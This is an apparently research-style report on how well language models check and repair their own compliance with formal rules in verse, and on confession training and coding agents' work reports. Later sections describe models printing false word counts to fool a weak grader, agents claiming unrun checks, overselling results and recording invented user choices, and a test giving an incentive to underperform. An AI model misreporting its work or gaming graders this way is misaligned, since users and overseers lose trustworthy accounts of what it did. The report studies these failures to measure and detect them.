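Verifiers give calibration research more exact labels than it often has. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether answers agreed, and Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to mark free-form answers, so errors by those judges affect the results. A letter search makes no such errors, but a metre checker does, and its errors can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of the sonnets passed but about 81 per cent were valid, so a model that gave the correct figure of 81 per cent would appear 41 points too confident.

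A model given the same prompt twenty times will write different haiku, and a verifier can check them all. If 12 pass, the model's chance of success on that prompt is about 60 per cent, with a standard error of 11 points. The researcher can then compare the model's forecast with that estimate instead of with a single pass or failure.

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) built prompts with up to 20 constraints and found that compliance varied with the constraints' type, number and position. A researcher can easily adjust difficulty by keeping the topic fixed and adding rules until a model goes from nearly always passing to nearly always failing. If the model is calibrated, its confidence should fall at the same rate as its pass rate.

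Prompts with several rules also allow a test of coherence that needs no verifier. Suppose a model states a confidence *c*ⱼ for each of *k* rules and *c*_all for keeping them all. Whatever the links between failures, probability theory requires

1 − Σⱼ(1 − *c*ⱼ) ≤ *c*_all ≤ the smallest *c*ⱼ

If a model gives itself a 95 per cent chance of following each of eight rules, its figure for following all eight must lie between 60 and 95 per cent to be coherent. If failures were independent, the figure would be 66 per cent. It could be 95 per cent only if all eight rules failed in exactly the same poems, and Vasileva's data show that failures of different rules are only weakly linked. Coherence is weak evidence that a model can predict its own compliance, since a model that gives 100 per cent for everything is also coherent.

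### The missing experiment

A direct test could use 400 prompts, 100 each with one, two, four and eight rules. The rules should cover letters, word counts and syllables, and each prompt should have a known solution, so that no failure is due to an impossible request. The model would answer each prompt 20 times in separate conversations, producing 8,000 texts. The average pass rate for each number of rules would have a standard error of at most five percentage points.

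The researcher would ask the model for the probability that its text meets each rule, and that it meets them all, at three times: before writing, straight after writing, and in a new conversation that contains only the request and the finished text. Because a model could draft the poem in its reasoning before giving the first estimate, the researcher would need to switch reasoning off for that question or check a record of the reasoning for a draft. The researcher would also need to count refusals separately, because a model that declines a request it expects to fail may be showing good judgement.

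The model's forecasts would have to beat simple alternatives, such as a constant equal to its average pass rate or a formula, fitted to other prompts, that predicts success from the number and kinds of rules. If the forecasts made before writing do no better than the formula, they reflect at most how hard each request is. A second model should also forecast the first one's success. If it does equally well, the first model's confidence probably reflects general knowledge about language models rather than special knowledge of itself.

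When a model rates its confidence after writing, the most informative comparison is among the 20 texts for a single prompt. The request is equally difficult for all 20, so the model can rank passing texts above failing ones only by responding to something in the texts or in how it wrote them. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the model's confidence, even if well calibrated on average, doesn't help a user choose which text to trust.

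## Can models find and repair their own violations?

Language models repair faulty verse more reliably when a program identifies the fault than when they have to find it themselves. To fix the frog poem on its own, a model has to detect that the poem breaks a rule, locate the "e" in "A frog jumps into the pool", and change the line without breaking another rule. Deleting "the" removes the "e" but leaves the line a syllable short, while changing "the" to "a" satisfies both rules.

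A model may correctly identify the pattern a poem should follow and still make mistakes in locating where the poem breaks it. In Tiryaki's test on Ottoman verse, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the metre of almost every poem but scored only 84 out of 100 at marking the syllables where the poet had departed from it. The score penalises both missed departures and syllables wrongly marked as departures.

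### Do models notice a broken rule?

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, tested how well models judge whether a text follows explicit rules. They prepared 820 texts, each with a prompt that set rules such as word count, required keywords, topic and tone. Of these, 391 followed every rule and 429 broke at least one. GPT-4.1 rejected only two of the good texts, but it passed 347 of the faulty ones, so it caught only 19 per cent of the faulty texts.

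Many of the faulty texts had the right topic and tone but the wrong number of words, and GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number instead of counting. A more elaborate prompt that made it work through the rules step by step reduced the number of faulty texts it accepted to 41, but it then rejected 173 of the good texts (44 per cent). Because the texts were prepared in advance, these figures don't include any bias a model may have toward its own work.

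A possible explanation, from *When Verification Fails* (2026), is that models check the most conspicuous condition and accept the answer if it holds. A model that counted the frog poem's syllables and found 5-7-5 might stop there without searching for an "e". The paper suggests that most training tasks reward finding some evidence for an answer, whereas a verifier must confirm every condition. It tested self-checking with GPT-4o mini on mathematics and science problems, so applying the explanation to verse is a guess.

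Models also make mistakes when identifying rhymes, even when they can write them. For *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to list the rhymes in 100 poems in each of seven languages. They scored the lists from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed and false rhymes. In English, the models scored between 0.57 and 0.67 against human annotators, while two annotators scored 0.88 against each other. RhymeTagger, a much simpler program that learns rhymes from word pairs recurring at line ends, scored 0.86. The models did better in French, where Claude agreed with one annotator as closely as the two annotators agreed with each other.

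The models' mistakes suggest that they relied on spelling. They missed the rhyme between "praise" and "days", and they grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone", which share only a final "e". One model treated a ballad as couplets although its alternate lines rhymed, so it paired "head" with "stallion" and "bass" with "rapscallion". Models also fall back on common rhyme schemes when they write. A model that wrote couplets by mistake might therefore assume couplets again when it checks the poem, and find nothing wrong.

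Letter rules should be easier to check, at least for models that reason before they answer. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which explicit reasoning, rather than greater size or further training, reliably made models count letters correctly. But the model has to apply that reasoning to the finished text. In about half the cases in Senthil Kumar's experiment, the part of the reasoning most relevant to a rule came in the first third, when the model could check only a plan or a draft.

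### Models that write their own checkers

A model that can't count words reliably can still write a program that counts them correctly. Su and colleagues built a system in which the model splits the prompt into separate rules and decides which ones code can test. It writes a short Python program for each of those and judges the others, such as tone, by reading the text. A logic solver then combines the results. The table compares this system with other ways of using GPT-4.1 as a judge.

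| Method | Faulty texts passed (of 429) | Good texts rejected (of 391) |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole text | 347 | 2 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 |
| Debate between three assigned roles | 117 | 60 |
| Separate judgement of each rule | 81 | 49 |
| Separate rules, with code where possible | 23 | 18 |

Separating the rules reduced total errors from 349 to 130, and adding code reduced them to 41. DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-Max improved by similar amounts. GPT-4o mini did worse with its own checkers than without them, because it misclassified at least one rule in 508 of the 820 prompts. For example, it tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

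All 23 faulty texts passed because GPT-4.1 changed them while copying them into the checker, and the changed versions followed the rules. Similarly, a model searching its poem for the letter "e" could type in "a pool" when the poem says something else, and get a correct result for the wrong text. A developer can prevent this by having the system pass the stored text directly to the checker.

Code helps most with rules that are easy to program. A search for "e" takes one line of Python, but a checker for iambic pentameter that a model writes on the spot will have the same trouble with names, old pronunciations and reversed feet as any other scansion program.

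### Repair with a syllable counter

*Refining Metrical Constraints in LLM-Generated Poetry with Feedback* (Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2025) tested repair in 3,234 sessions with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each session began with a request for a poem with 4, 7, 8 or 14 lines, or for four lines of 8, 10 or 13 syllables each. One of the two models or the rule-based tool Erato then checked the poem. If the checker found lines with the wrong number of syllables, the model that wrote the poem received the syllable count for each of those lines and a request for a new poem. Sessions ended when the checker accepted a poem or after ten rounds.

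In a pilot on six published poems, Erato counted the syllables correctly in 76 per cent of lines, Gemma in 62 per cent and Llama in 25 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a total of 71 lines. With so few lines, Erato's lead over Gemma could be partly chance, but Llama was clearly much worse. If errors are independent from line to line, Erato would accept a flawless four-line poem 33 per cent of the time (0.76⁴), Gemma 15 per cent and Llama 0.4 per cent.

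The models also raised false alarms about the number of lines, which is much easier to count. Erato found the wrong number of lines in 6 of 308 sessions with Llama as the writer. In the same number of sessions with the same prompts, Llama flagged its own line counts 25 times and Gemma flagged Llama's 45 times.

The checkers rejected all of Llama's first drafts in the syllable tests and 97 per cent of Gemma's. With feedback from Erato, 76 per cent of Llama's poems had the right number of syllables in every line after an average of 6.4 rounds. Gemma improved less with the same feedback.

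Feedback from the models also helped, but less. Sessions with a model as the checker averaged between 8.4 and 9.4 rounds, close to the limit of ten. When Gemma was the checker, neither writer improved much in the second half of a session.

Erato also scored the final poems, so the 76 per cent measures agreement with a program that had miscounted about a quarter of the pilot lines. In one session, Llama had to write four lines of 13 syllables about a briefcase. Its first draft ended with "Filling hands with weighty load". After five rounds of feedback, that last line had become "Filling hands with weighty heavy loads slowly today". The first line had grown into "Leather-bound and sturdy frame structure strongly", which has 11 syllables. Erato counted 13 and accepted the poem. It had counted two syllables too many in every draft of that line, so its feedback steered Llama towards 11 syllables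 instead of 13.

Llama did use the information about where the faults were. Once Erato had accepted the second line of the briefcase poem, Llama changed only the other lines. But it fixed the faulty lines by adding words at the end, where the rhymes were. The share of Llama's lines that rhymed with another line fell from 70 per cent in the first drafts to 18 per cent in the last. In a poem about a router, "flowing fast and free" became "flowing free now", which no longer rhymed with "you and me". The prompts had not asked for rhyme, so these poems broke no rule, but if rhyme had been required, the repairs would have created new violations.

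Gemma kept its rhymes (88 per cent at the start and 89 per cent at the end) because it rewrote lines in pairs, but the rewrites often failed to fix the syllable count. When a poem about garbage needed ten syllables per line, the feedback listed counts of 8, 9, 7 and 7. Gemma's new quatrain rhymed neatly but had seven syllables in every line.

Stronger models revise verse with more skill, though a revision can still disturb the metre of a regular line. For the essay *Human Perception at a Red Light*, GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a sonnet in March 2026 and revised it after three other models critiqued it. The original line "It marks the car that moves a breath ahead" is regular pentameter. The revised line, "The screen brackets the car that moves ahead", puts the stressed first syllable of "brackets" in a weak position. Poets sometimes allow this at the start of a phrase, but a simple checker would pass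 the old line and fail the new one. The essay's author thought revision had improved the poems overall, mostly in local details. No program checked the metre.

### Repair with a rhyme checker

Feedback from a program also produced large gains in Modern Greek. In *LLMs Got Rhyme?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) had three models write short poems with a specified type of rhyme. Greek rhymes are classified by whether the stress falls on the last, second-last or third-last syllable, and a prompt could add further conditions, such as matching consonants before the stressed vowel. A program worked out the sounds from the spelling and reported each fault to the model, which could make up to 15 attempts.

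In a separate test, the models had to name the type of rhyme in published verse. The table gives each model's best score on this test and the share of its poems that were valid, both as percentages.

| Model | Rhymes named correctly | Valid poems without the checker | Valid poems with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 0.0 | 42.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 42.3 | 3.8 | 73.1 |

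The model that was best at naming rhymes was the worst of the three at producing them. The table's last column corresponds to 9, 11 and 19 valid poems out of only 26 writing tasks. The gap between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The naming scores are much closer (they fit 14, 13 and 11 correct answers out of 26), so that ranking could easily change in a larger test. The results still show that a model can be fairly good at producing rhymes under a checker without being good at naming them.

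Some of the gain probably came from extra attempts rather than from the feedback. Claude 3.7 produced one valid poem in 26 without the checker. At that rate, 15 attempts would produce at least one valid poem 44 per cent of the time, even with no feedback beyond an instruction to try again. Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o produced none, but a model with a true success rate of 3 per cent would often fail 26 times in a row, and it would succeed within 15 attempts 37 per cent of the time. That is close to what both models achieved with detailed feedback. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina did not test retries without detailed feedback, so only Claude 3.7's result suggests that the feedback itself helped, and even that comparison depends on its single success without the checker.

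The traces show models responding to the feedback. GPT-4o first rhymed two verbs stressed on the second-last syllable. After the program reported the mismatch, GPT-4o switched to verbs stressed on the third-last, as the prompt required. The new endings, "-ísoume" and "-íxoume", differ by a consonant, so the accepted rhyme was imperfect.

A repair can also satisfy the checker but break the grammar. Claude 4.5 had ended two lines of a love poem with "agapó" ("I love") and "xéro" ("I know"), which don't rhyme. It replaced "xéro" with "krató" ("I hold"), which rhymes with "agapó", and the program accepted the pair. But the new line literally means "a sweet dream that I hold me". The correct verb form, "it holds", wouldn't have rhymed. Models also invented words to fit the pattern, such as "pyrafí" for "fire-coloured", formed like "chrysafí" ("gold-coloured"). Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina regard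 some of these as plausible poetic coinages, but the rhyme program would also accept a meaningless word.

### Does reflection do more than a second attempt?

Researchers often ask a model to explain what went wrong before it tries again, a procedure called reflection. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested it on a task with explicit rules and many possible answers. They asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

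A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy an existing item from the test. Only 59 of the first 256 questions were valid. The researchers then told each model which questions had failed, so the experiment tested whether models could repair failures, not whether they could notice them. In three conditions, the model wrote an explanation of the failure, keywords or step-by-step instructions, and used what it had written in a new attempt. In a fourth, it tried again without writing any of these.

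Of 120 failures the researchers classified, 97 (81 per cent) recurred in the same category after reflection. In one case, o4-mini wrongly argued that a riddle about lily pads was not part of the test and submitted it. When told that it had failed, it repeated the argument and submitted the riddle again.

The 81 per cent figure makes reflection look worse than it was, because a few categories account for most failures. Among the second attempts that failed, 85.4 per cent failed in the same way as the first. If failures had fallen into categories at random, in their usual proportions, 74.7 per cent would have matched. Models therefore repeated their mistakes only about 11 percentage points more often than expected by chance.

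Language models also judged the questions, and a question failed if any of the three judges rejected it. On a sample of the items, their verdicts agreed only moderately with people's (kappa 0.54), though the two human raters agreed no better with each other until they had discussed their differences. A judge that wrongly rejects a certain kind of question will do so both times, which would count as a recurring failure.

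Reflection raised the average share of valid questions from 23 to 44 per cent. A second attempt alone would explain most of that gain. If each failed question had the same chance of success on a second attempt as on the first, the share would rise from 17 to 31 per cent when models invented questions (it rose to 28) and from 29 to 49 per cent when they adapted known puzzles (it rose to 60). Trying again did about as well as using keywords or instructions, while written explanations recovered roughly one more question. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the others.

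Results on other tasks are similar. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reviews earlier research in which self-correction without outside feedback often failed to improve a model's answers and sometimes made them worse. According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a wrong assumption can remain through several rounds of revision while the answer improves only superficially.

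Checking an answer can help a model even when it doesn't find a mistake of its own. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, gave models a trivial answer, such as "1", to check before they solved a mathematics problem. This beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning in models of many sizes, using 20 to 50 per cent more tokens. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a model that checks a price of $1 for the ball has to write that the bat would then cost $2 and the pair $3, so it uses both conditions of the puzzle, including the one that the tempting answer ignores. Because the "1" contains no information about the model's own errors, a better answer after a check is not evidence that the model found one of them.

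Wu and Yao also found that models got worse over repeated rounds when they could see all their earlier attempts and reasoning, and did better when they saw only the latest answer. They tested this on mathematics, but the briefcase poem may be similar. Llama could see every earlier draft, and it kept padding the same four lines instead of starting again.

### When a self-check adds information

A simple model of checking separates the value of the check from the value of another attempt. Let *p* be the chance that a draft complies. As before, let *s* be the chance that the check accepts a valid text and *t* the chance that it rejects an invalid one. Suppose that the model rewrites every rejected text from scratch, with the same chance *p* of success. One round of checking turns failures into passes with probability (1 − *p*)*tp*, and passes into failures with probability *p*(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*).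 The difference is

gain = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* + *t* − 1)

If a check rejects good and bad texts equally often, *s* + *t* is 1 and the gain is zero, however much the model rewrites. With a perfect check, *s* + *t* is 2. A model that complies half the time would then gain 25 percentage points from one round, even though it gets no information about what was wrong.

The gain from rewriting depends heavily on how the draft is checked. Given GPT-4.1's error rates in Su and colleagues' test, rewriting would add 4.7 points for the same model that complies half the time after one judgement of the whole text, 11.5 after the step-by-step prompt and 22.5 after a check with code. These figures are probably upper limits, because repeated attempts at one prompt tend to fail together and a model may judge its own drafts less well than prepared texts.

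Telling a model where the fault is can help more than this, because the model no longer has to start from scratch. Su and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on nine prompts that GPT-4.1 had failed. When the model was told which rule it had broken and how, it fixed all nine texts in fewer than five rounds. When it was told only that the text had failed, it fixed five in fewer than three rounds and one after 11, but did not fix the other three in 15. Another attempt was therefore enough for about half of these prompts, while the rest needed a diagnosis. Word counts were among the hardest rules to satisfy.

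A self-check adds information when it uses a method the model did not use while writing, such as spelling out each word of a lipogram, running a word counter on the stored text, or judging each rule separately. Rereading a poem and judging its rhymes by spelling, or estimating its length a second time, mostly repeats the process that caused the error. A model told only to "check your work" may do either kind of check.

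## When a model says it has checked its work, has it?

A poem alone rarely shows whether the model that wrote it also checked it. Coding agents, models that edit files and run commands by themselves, provide better evidence because the software around them logs each command. In 2026 several groups compared such logs with the agents' reports. Agents sometimes reported checks they had not run, but more often they did some real work and claimed more than it had shown.

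### Three kinds of statement

A model can say that a poem follows the rules, say that it has checked the poem, or show the result of a check, such as a syllable count after each line. Testing each of these claims requires different evidence.

| Statement | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "No letter e" | A letter search that finds no "e" | A letter search that finds one |
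| "I ran a search for the letter e" | A log of a search run after the last change to the poem | A complete log with no such search |
| "(5)" after a line | A count of five syllables, which confirms the number but not that the model counted | Any other count, which means that the model miscounted or didn't count |

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) sets out rules for testing claims against a log. A program can confirm that an agent used a tool by checking only the events cited as evidence, but to confirm that the agent didn't use it, the program must check every recorded tool call. A claim about order, such as "I ran the search after the last edit", needs two separate events as evidence. A successful test supports only the exact fact tested, so a logged search for "e" confirms that the model ran the search but doesn't show that it read the result correctly.

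"I checked every letter" is harder to test, because the model may have done it in its reasoning without using a tool. Written reasoning is also a weaker record than a log. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a sentence of reasoning as a check only if it performs or starts one. This rule excludes "Let me think again" but includes "Let me double-check the arithmetic here", which a model could write without recomputing anything. The absence of a written check doesn't prove that none occurred either, because models increasingly solve problems without visible reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link this trend to better pretraining and some changes in architecture.

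The syllable counts a model displays beside its lines can be tested without any record of its working. If a model labels every line of a poem "(5)", the labels will be right for all the five-syllable lines, whether it counted or copied the number from the prompt. Only lines of other lengths can show which it did. But a model that counts may repair the lines it finds wrong, leaving only the ones it miscounted. A researcher can avoid this by having the model label lines that someone else wrote, and by changing the target in the prompt while keeping the lines the same. If the labels change with the target, the model isn't counting.

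### The false word counts

The chef's letter in OpenAI's account of confessions contains false checks of its sentence lengths. The sentences are labelled as having 12, 18 and 12 words, as the user requested, but they have 11, 19 and 20. An error of one word could be a miscount, but an error of eight is hard to explain that way. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) marks the exchange as translated, so the model's original sentences may have had different lengths. However, the model's later report also stated that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

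The part of the model's reasoning that OpenAI prints contains no count of any sentence, only the doubt about exact counts.

The labels resulted from training. Barak and colleagues explain that OpenAI deliberately trained the model with a weaker model as the judge, and that this judge was bad at counting. The model learned to get sentences of the wrong length past the judge by printing the required number after them. As training went on, the judge caught a smaller share of the answers that broke the rule.

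After the letter, OpenAI asked the model to report on how well it had followed its instructions. The report listed the rule on sentence length as broken. OpenAI says the model had used the labels to "trick the grader" and then admitted to this. But as OpenAI paraphrases it, the report only mentions the labels and describes a failed attempt, without saying that the labels were meant to mislead anyone.

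### How OpenAI trains a model to confess

A confession is a second output that the model writes after its answer when a system message requests it. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one and why, and notes anything uncertain. A separate judge model scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and its treatment of uncertainties. This score rewards only the confession, so a model that admits to breaking a rule keeps whatever reward its answer earned and gains more for the admission.

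OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, in this way. The ML Safety Newsletter reports that the confession step was part of 25 per cent of training. The judge didn't need to be told whether the answer had really complied, so OpenAI could use the method on ordinary training tasks that have no verifier.

A model might learn to fool this judge too, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should usually earn more reward. In their example, a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 per cent chance of passing by a trick, so training favours the trick. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than denying it.

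The word-count experiment supports this argument. The same weak judge scored both the letters and the confessions, and by the end of training the confessions reported nearly 100 per cent of the model's failures. Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also highly accurate when the text had complied, so the model was not simply confessing every time. This result is the most relevant to this report because it concerns exact rules on form that a program can check.

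### What the 4.4 per cent means

OpenAI tested the model on several sets of tasks designed to induce misbehaviour, including breaking instructions. On average, the probability that the model failed to comply and then didn't confess was 4.4 per cent. This is a share of all responses, not of the failures:

P(fails and doesn't confess) = P(fails) × P(doesn't confess, given that it failed)

If the model failed 20 per cent of the time, 22 per cent of its failures went unreported (0.044 / 0.20). That share would be 9 per cent at a failure rate of 50 per cent, and 88 per cent at a failure rate of 5 per cent. A model that failed 4.4 per cent of the time and never reported a failure would also score 4.4 per cent.

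A low figure can therefore come from rare failures as well as from honest reports. OpenAI designed its tests to provoke failures, so the share of failures that went unreported was probably well below the 88 per cent in the last example. But we can't tell from the average how often the model would admit a broken letter rule in ordinary use, where the failure rate and the difficulty of noticing a failure may be different.

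### Honest reports can still be wrong

OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is good news about the model's honesty, but the training rewards the model for reporting what it believes it did, so a confession is only its best guess about its own work. If the model misses the "e" in "A frog jumps into the pool", it will honestly report that the line has none.

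This limit matters a lot for rules on form, because models often miss violations. In Su and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 recognised only 19 per cent of the faulty texts when it judged each text as a whole. A perfectly honest model with that detection rate would leave 81 per cent of its failures unreported. Confession training can help by making a model examine each rule separately, but a user who needs to know whether a poem complies should still run a verifier.

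Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because the untrained model already tended to report that it had behaved well or not mention the matter. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to mark an instruction as broken, while the untrained version more often said it was unsure. A model that says it is unsure is hardly hiding the problem, so some of the improvement may be greater thoroughness or decisiveness rather than greater honesty.

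Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. This gave it an incentive to give wrong answers on purpose. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model reported that its answers were wrong but not why it had given them, as with the chef's letter.

Confessions also worked when the model answered without any written reasoning. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may have more information about its own answer than an outside reader does, because it can still access the internal activity from when it wrote the answer. They haven't yet tested this by having the model report on another model's answers. If those reports were just as accurate, its confessions would probably depend on rereading the text rather than on that internal activity.

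### Comparing reports with logs

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of individual claims with records in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They took 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each with the record of the work before it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 per cent).

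Most of these were probably not false claims of checking. Yang and colleagues sorted a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 235, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, for instance by treating a real but limited test as proof that the whole program worked. Only 21 misreported the result of a check, and 13 misstated facts about an action, such as whether the agent had taken it. This set may undercount invented checks, because users can more easily see that a program still crashes than that a test never ran.

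One agent ran a tool that looks for faults in code but kept only one line of its output, which gave the number of files checked and noted that the tool had made no fixes. The agent then told the user that the code was clean. The line it had kept showed only that the check had finished, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent tested a plugin with a simulated version of the program it was meant for and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

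*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research group Transluce that also used SWE-chat, reports a much lower figure, with severe "overselling" in 1.8 per cent of sessions. The two results are compatible, because Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim, while Transluce's figure covers only cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent asked the user 16 questions through a faulty tool, and the answers all came back blank. The agent wrote down a specific decision for each question and saved them as the user's choices.

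Under Transluce's rules for judging a session, the claim "tests pass" is unsupported if the log contains no test. In a less obvious case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the link was on a page behind a login that the agent could not get past. The agent had some basis for the claim, because it had written the link and successfully put the new version online, but it had never seen the link. The rules count this as overselling, though as a close call.

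*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined four coding agents. For two of them, a program could read the logs of 288 steps, and in every one the agent ran the tests before its final message. Across all four agents, the study still confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more than it had achieved. In one, the agent said its one test had passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests that the researcher used for scoring.

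### Checks that come too early

A check made before the last edit is weak evidence about the finished work. If a model searches its text for the letter e, finds none, and then changes "a pool" back to "the pool", the text contains an e again, even though "I checked for the letter e" is still true. Three studies looked for this problem in the logs of coding agents.

*Soei* (2026) examined 893 episodes in which an agent had edited code. In about 25 per cent of them, the agent handed back control without an independent check after its last edit. An audit of the program that classified the episodes found errors in both directions, and correcting for them lowers the figure to about 23 per cent. An earlier version of the program had put the figure at 42 per cent, so a comparison with logs can be badly wrong if its verifier is poor. Not all of these episodes involve false claims, because an agent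 can skip a final check without saying that it made one.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examined an explicit claim, the flag "verified=true". It counted the flag as unsupported unless a relevant check followed the last change to the code, even if the code was correct. Unsupported flags appeared in 22 of 510 runs (4 per cent) with one version of the system and 32 of 510 (6 per cent) with another, a difference that could easily be chance. The rates are also uncertain because an AI assistant reviewed the records, without independent human reviewers.

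*AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents that build other agents. On one type of task, six reports were unsupported, and in four of those the agent said that the code worked but had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, said that its finished program produced the required reports, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Across two types of task, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. On this small sample, an agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success.

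### Why would a model make a false claim?

False claims like the labels on the chef's letter could have three explanations. The model may have miscounted. It may be imitating careful writers, who have usually done the work when they print a word count or say "I double-checked"; a model can learn to use these phrases without learning to check. Or training may have rewarded the claim because it convinced a grader. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, since training makes any rewarded phrase more common.

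A single exchange seldom shows whether a model has checked its work. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the mean of five numbers, gets a wrong answer, asks it to recheck and is told that the answer is confirmed. The chatbot may have repeated the sum and made the same mistake, or it may have given the usual reply to such a request without redoing the sum. The two explanations predict different results in controlled tests.

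| Explanation | Label on a 20-word sentence when the prompt asked for 12 | If the model must first number every word | During training with a judge that can't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | Close to 20 | The label becomes correct | No clear change |
| Imitation of careful writing | Usually 12 | The label probably becomes correct | False labels are present from the start |
| Pleasing a grader | 12 | The label may still be 12 | False labels become more common |

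The most telling result would be for a model to number the words up to 20 and then print "(12)". It would have the right count in its working, so neither miscounting nor a careless habit could easily explain the label. If numbering the words makes the labels accurate, the reason is less clear. The model may have needed a way to count, or it may have taken the request to number the words as a sign that someone would check.

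The grader is the best explanation for the labels in the chef's letter. They match the targets rather than the sentences, and the model learned to use them while training with a grader that accepted them. The first labels may still have come from imitation, because this kind of training can reinforce only what a model already writes sometimes.

Graders may often give this kind of encouragement. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer-service tasks in which a database records whether the agent really made the refund or booking. Agents reported success in 616 of their 1,730 failures (36 per cent). Five language models judged a sample of the conversations and gave higher completion scores to those with phrases such as "successfully" or "all set", whatever the outcome. If judges like these supplied the rewards in training, agents would learn to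 end with such phrases.

When agents failed airline tasks, they reported success 45 per cent of the time. The figure was 47 per cent for retail tasks but only 3 per cent for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also see whether a change had worked. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and Advani warns that more tests of this kind are needed to establish the cause.

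Some false claims begin with a misleading tool. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared agents that received the same tool results in two wordings, one complete and one missing important information. It found that agents overclaimed much less with the complete wording in all but one group of tasks. If a search tool returns at most 20 documents and displays only "Found 20", an agent that reports a total of 20 has misread an incomplete message. Developers could fix this error by improving the tool, but not by training the agent to be more honest.

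Access to a reliable check doesn't always prevent false claims either. In a simulated market, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found 137 false claims about payments. The agents could have checked every one in a ledger, and in 73 per cent of cases the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. The agents also made 70 false claims about deliveries. In about half of these cases, the agent had just looked at its inventory, which shows current stock but not whether a past delivery took place. A reviewer who searched the log only for any lookup would have accepted those claims as checked.

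A model with access to the log can find many false claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and work records. When asked only to find unfaithful claims, it found 60 per cent of those the researchers had identified. With a procedure based on the types of false claim they had observed, it found 87 per cent, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. Yang and colleagues caution that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. The detector also raises false alarms. For example, it rejected an agent's claim that installing a package had created a certain file because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, although the installation normally creates it.

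## How far do the results generalise, and how should a test be designed?

A model that reliably follows one set of formal rules may often break another. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 new rules that a program can check and attached them to 300 unpublished requests from real chatbot users. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent on this test, IFBench. By then many models, including some with only two billion parameters, scored above 80 per cent on IFEval's 25 familiar rules.

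Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval, meaning they learned its particular rules rather than how to follow rules in general. Many of the new rules are also harder, such as one that requires two statements for every question, and this probably explains part of the gap in scores. In a separate experiment that better isolates the effect of familiarity, Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on the same kinds of rule as the test but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's own range. Glaser's results for 5-7-5 and 6-8-6 poems fit this pattern.

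### What training on rules improves

If following formal rules reflected general carefulness, training a model to follow them should also improve its performance on other tasks. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, by rewarding it whenever a program found that its answer followed the rules. The table includes AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to general requests, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

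| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
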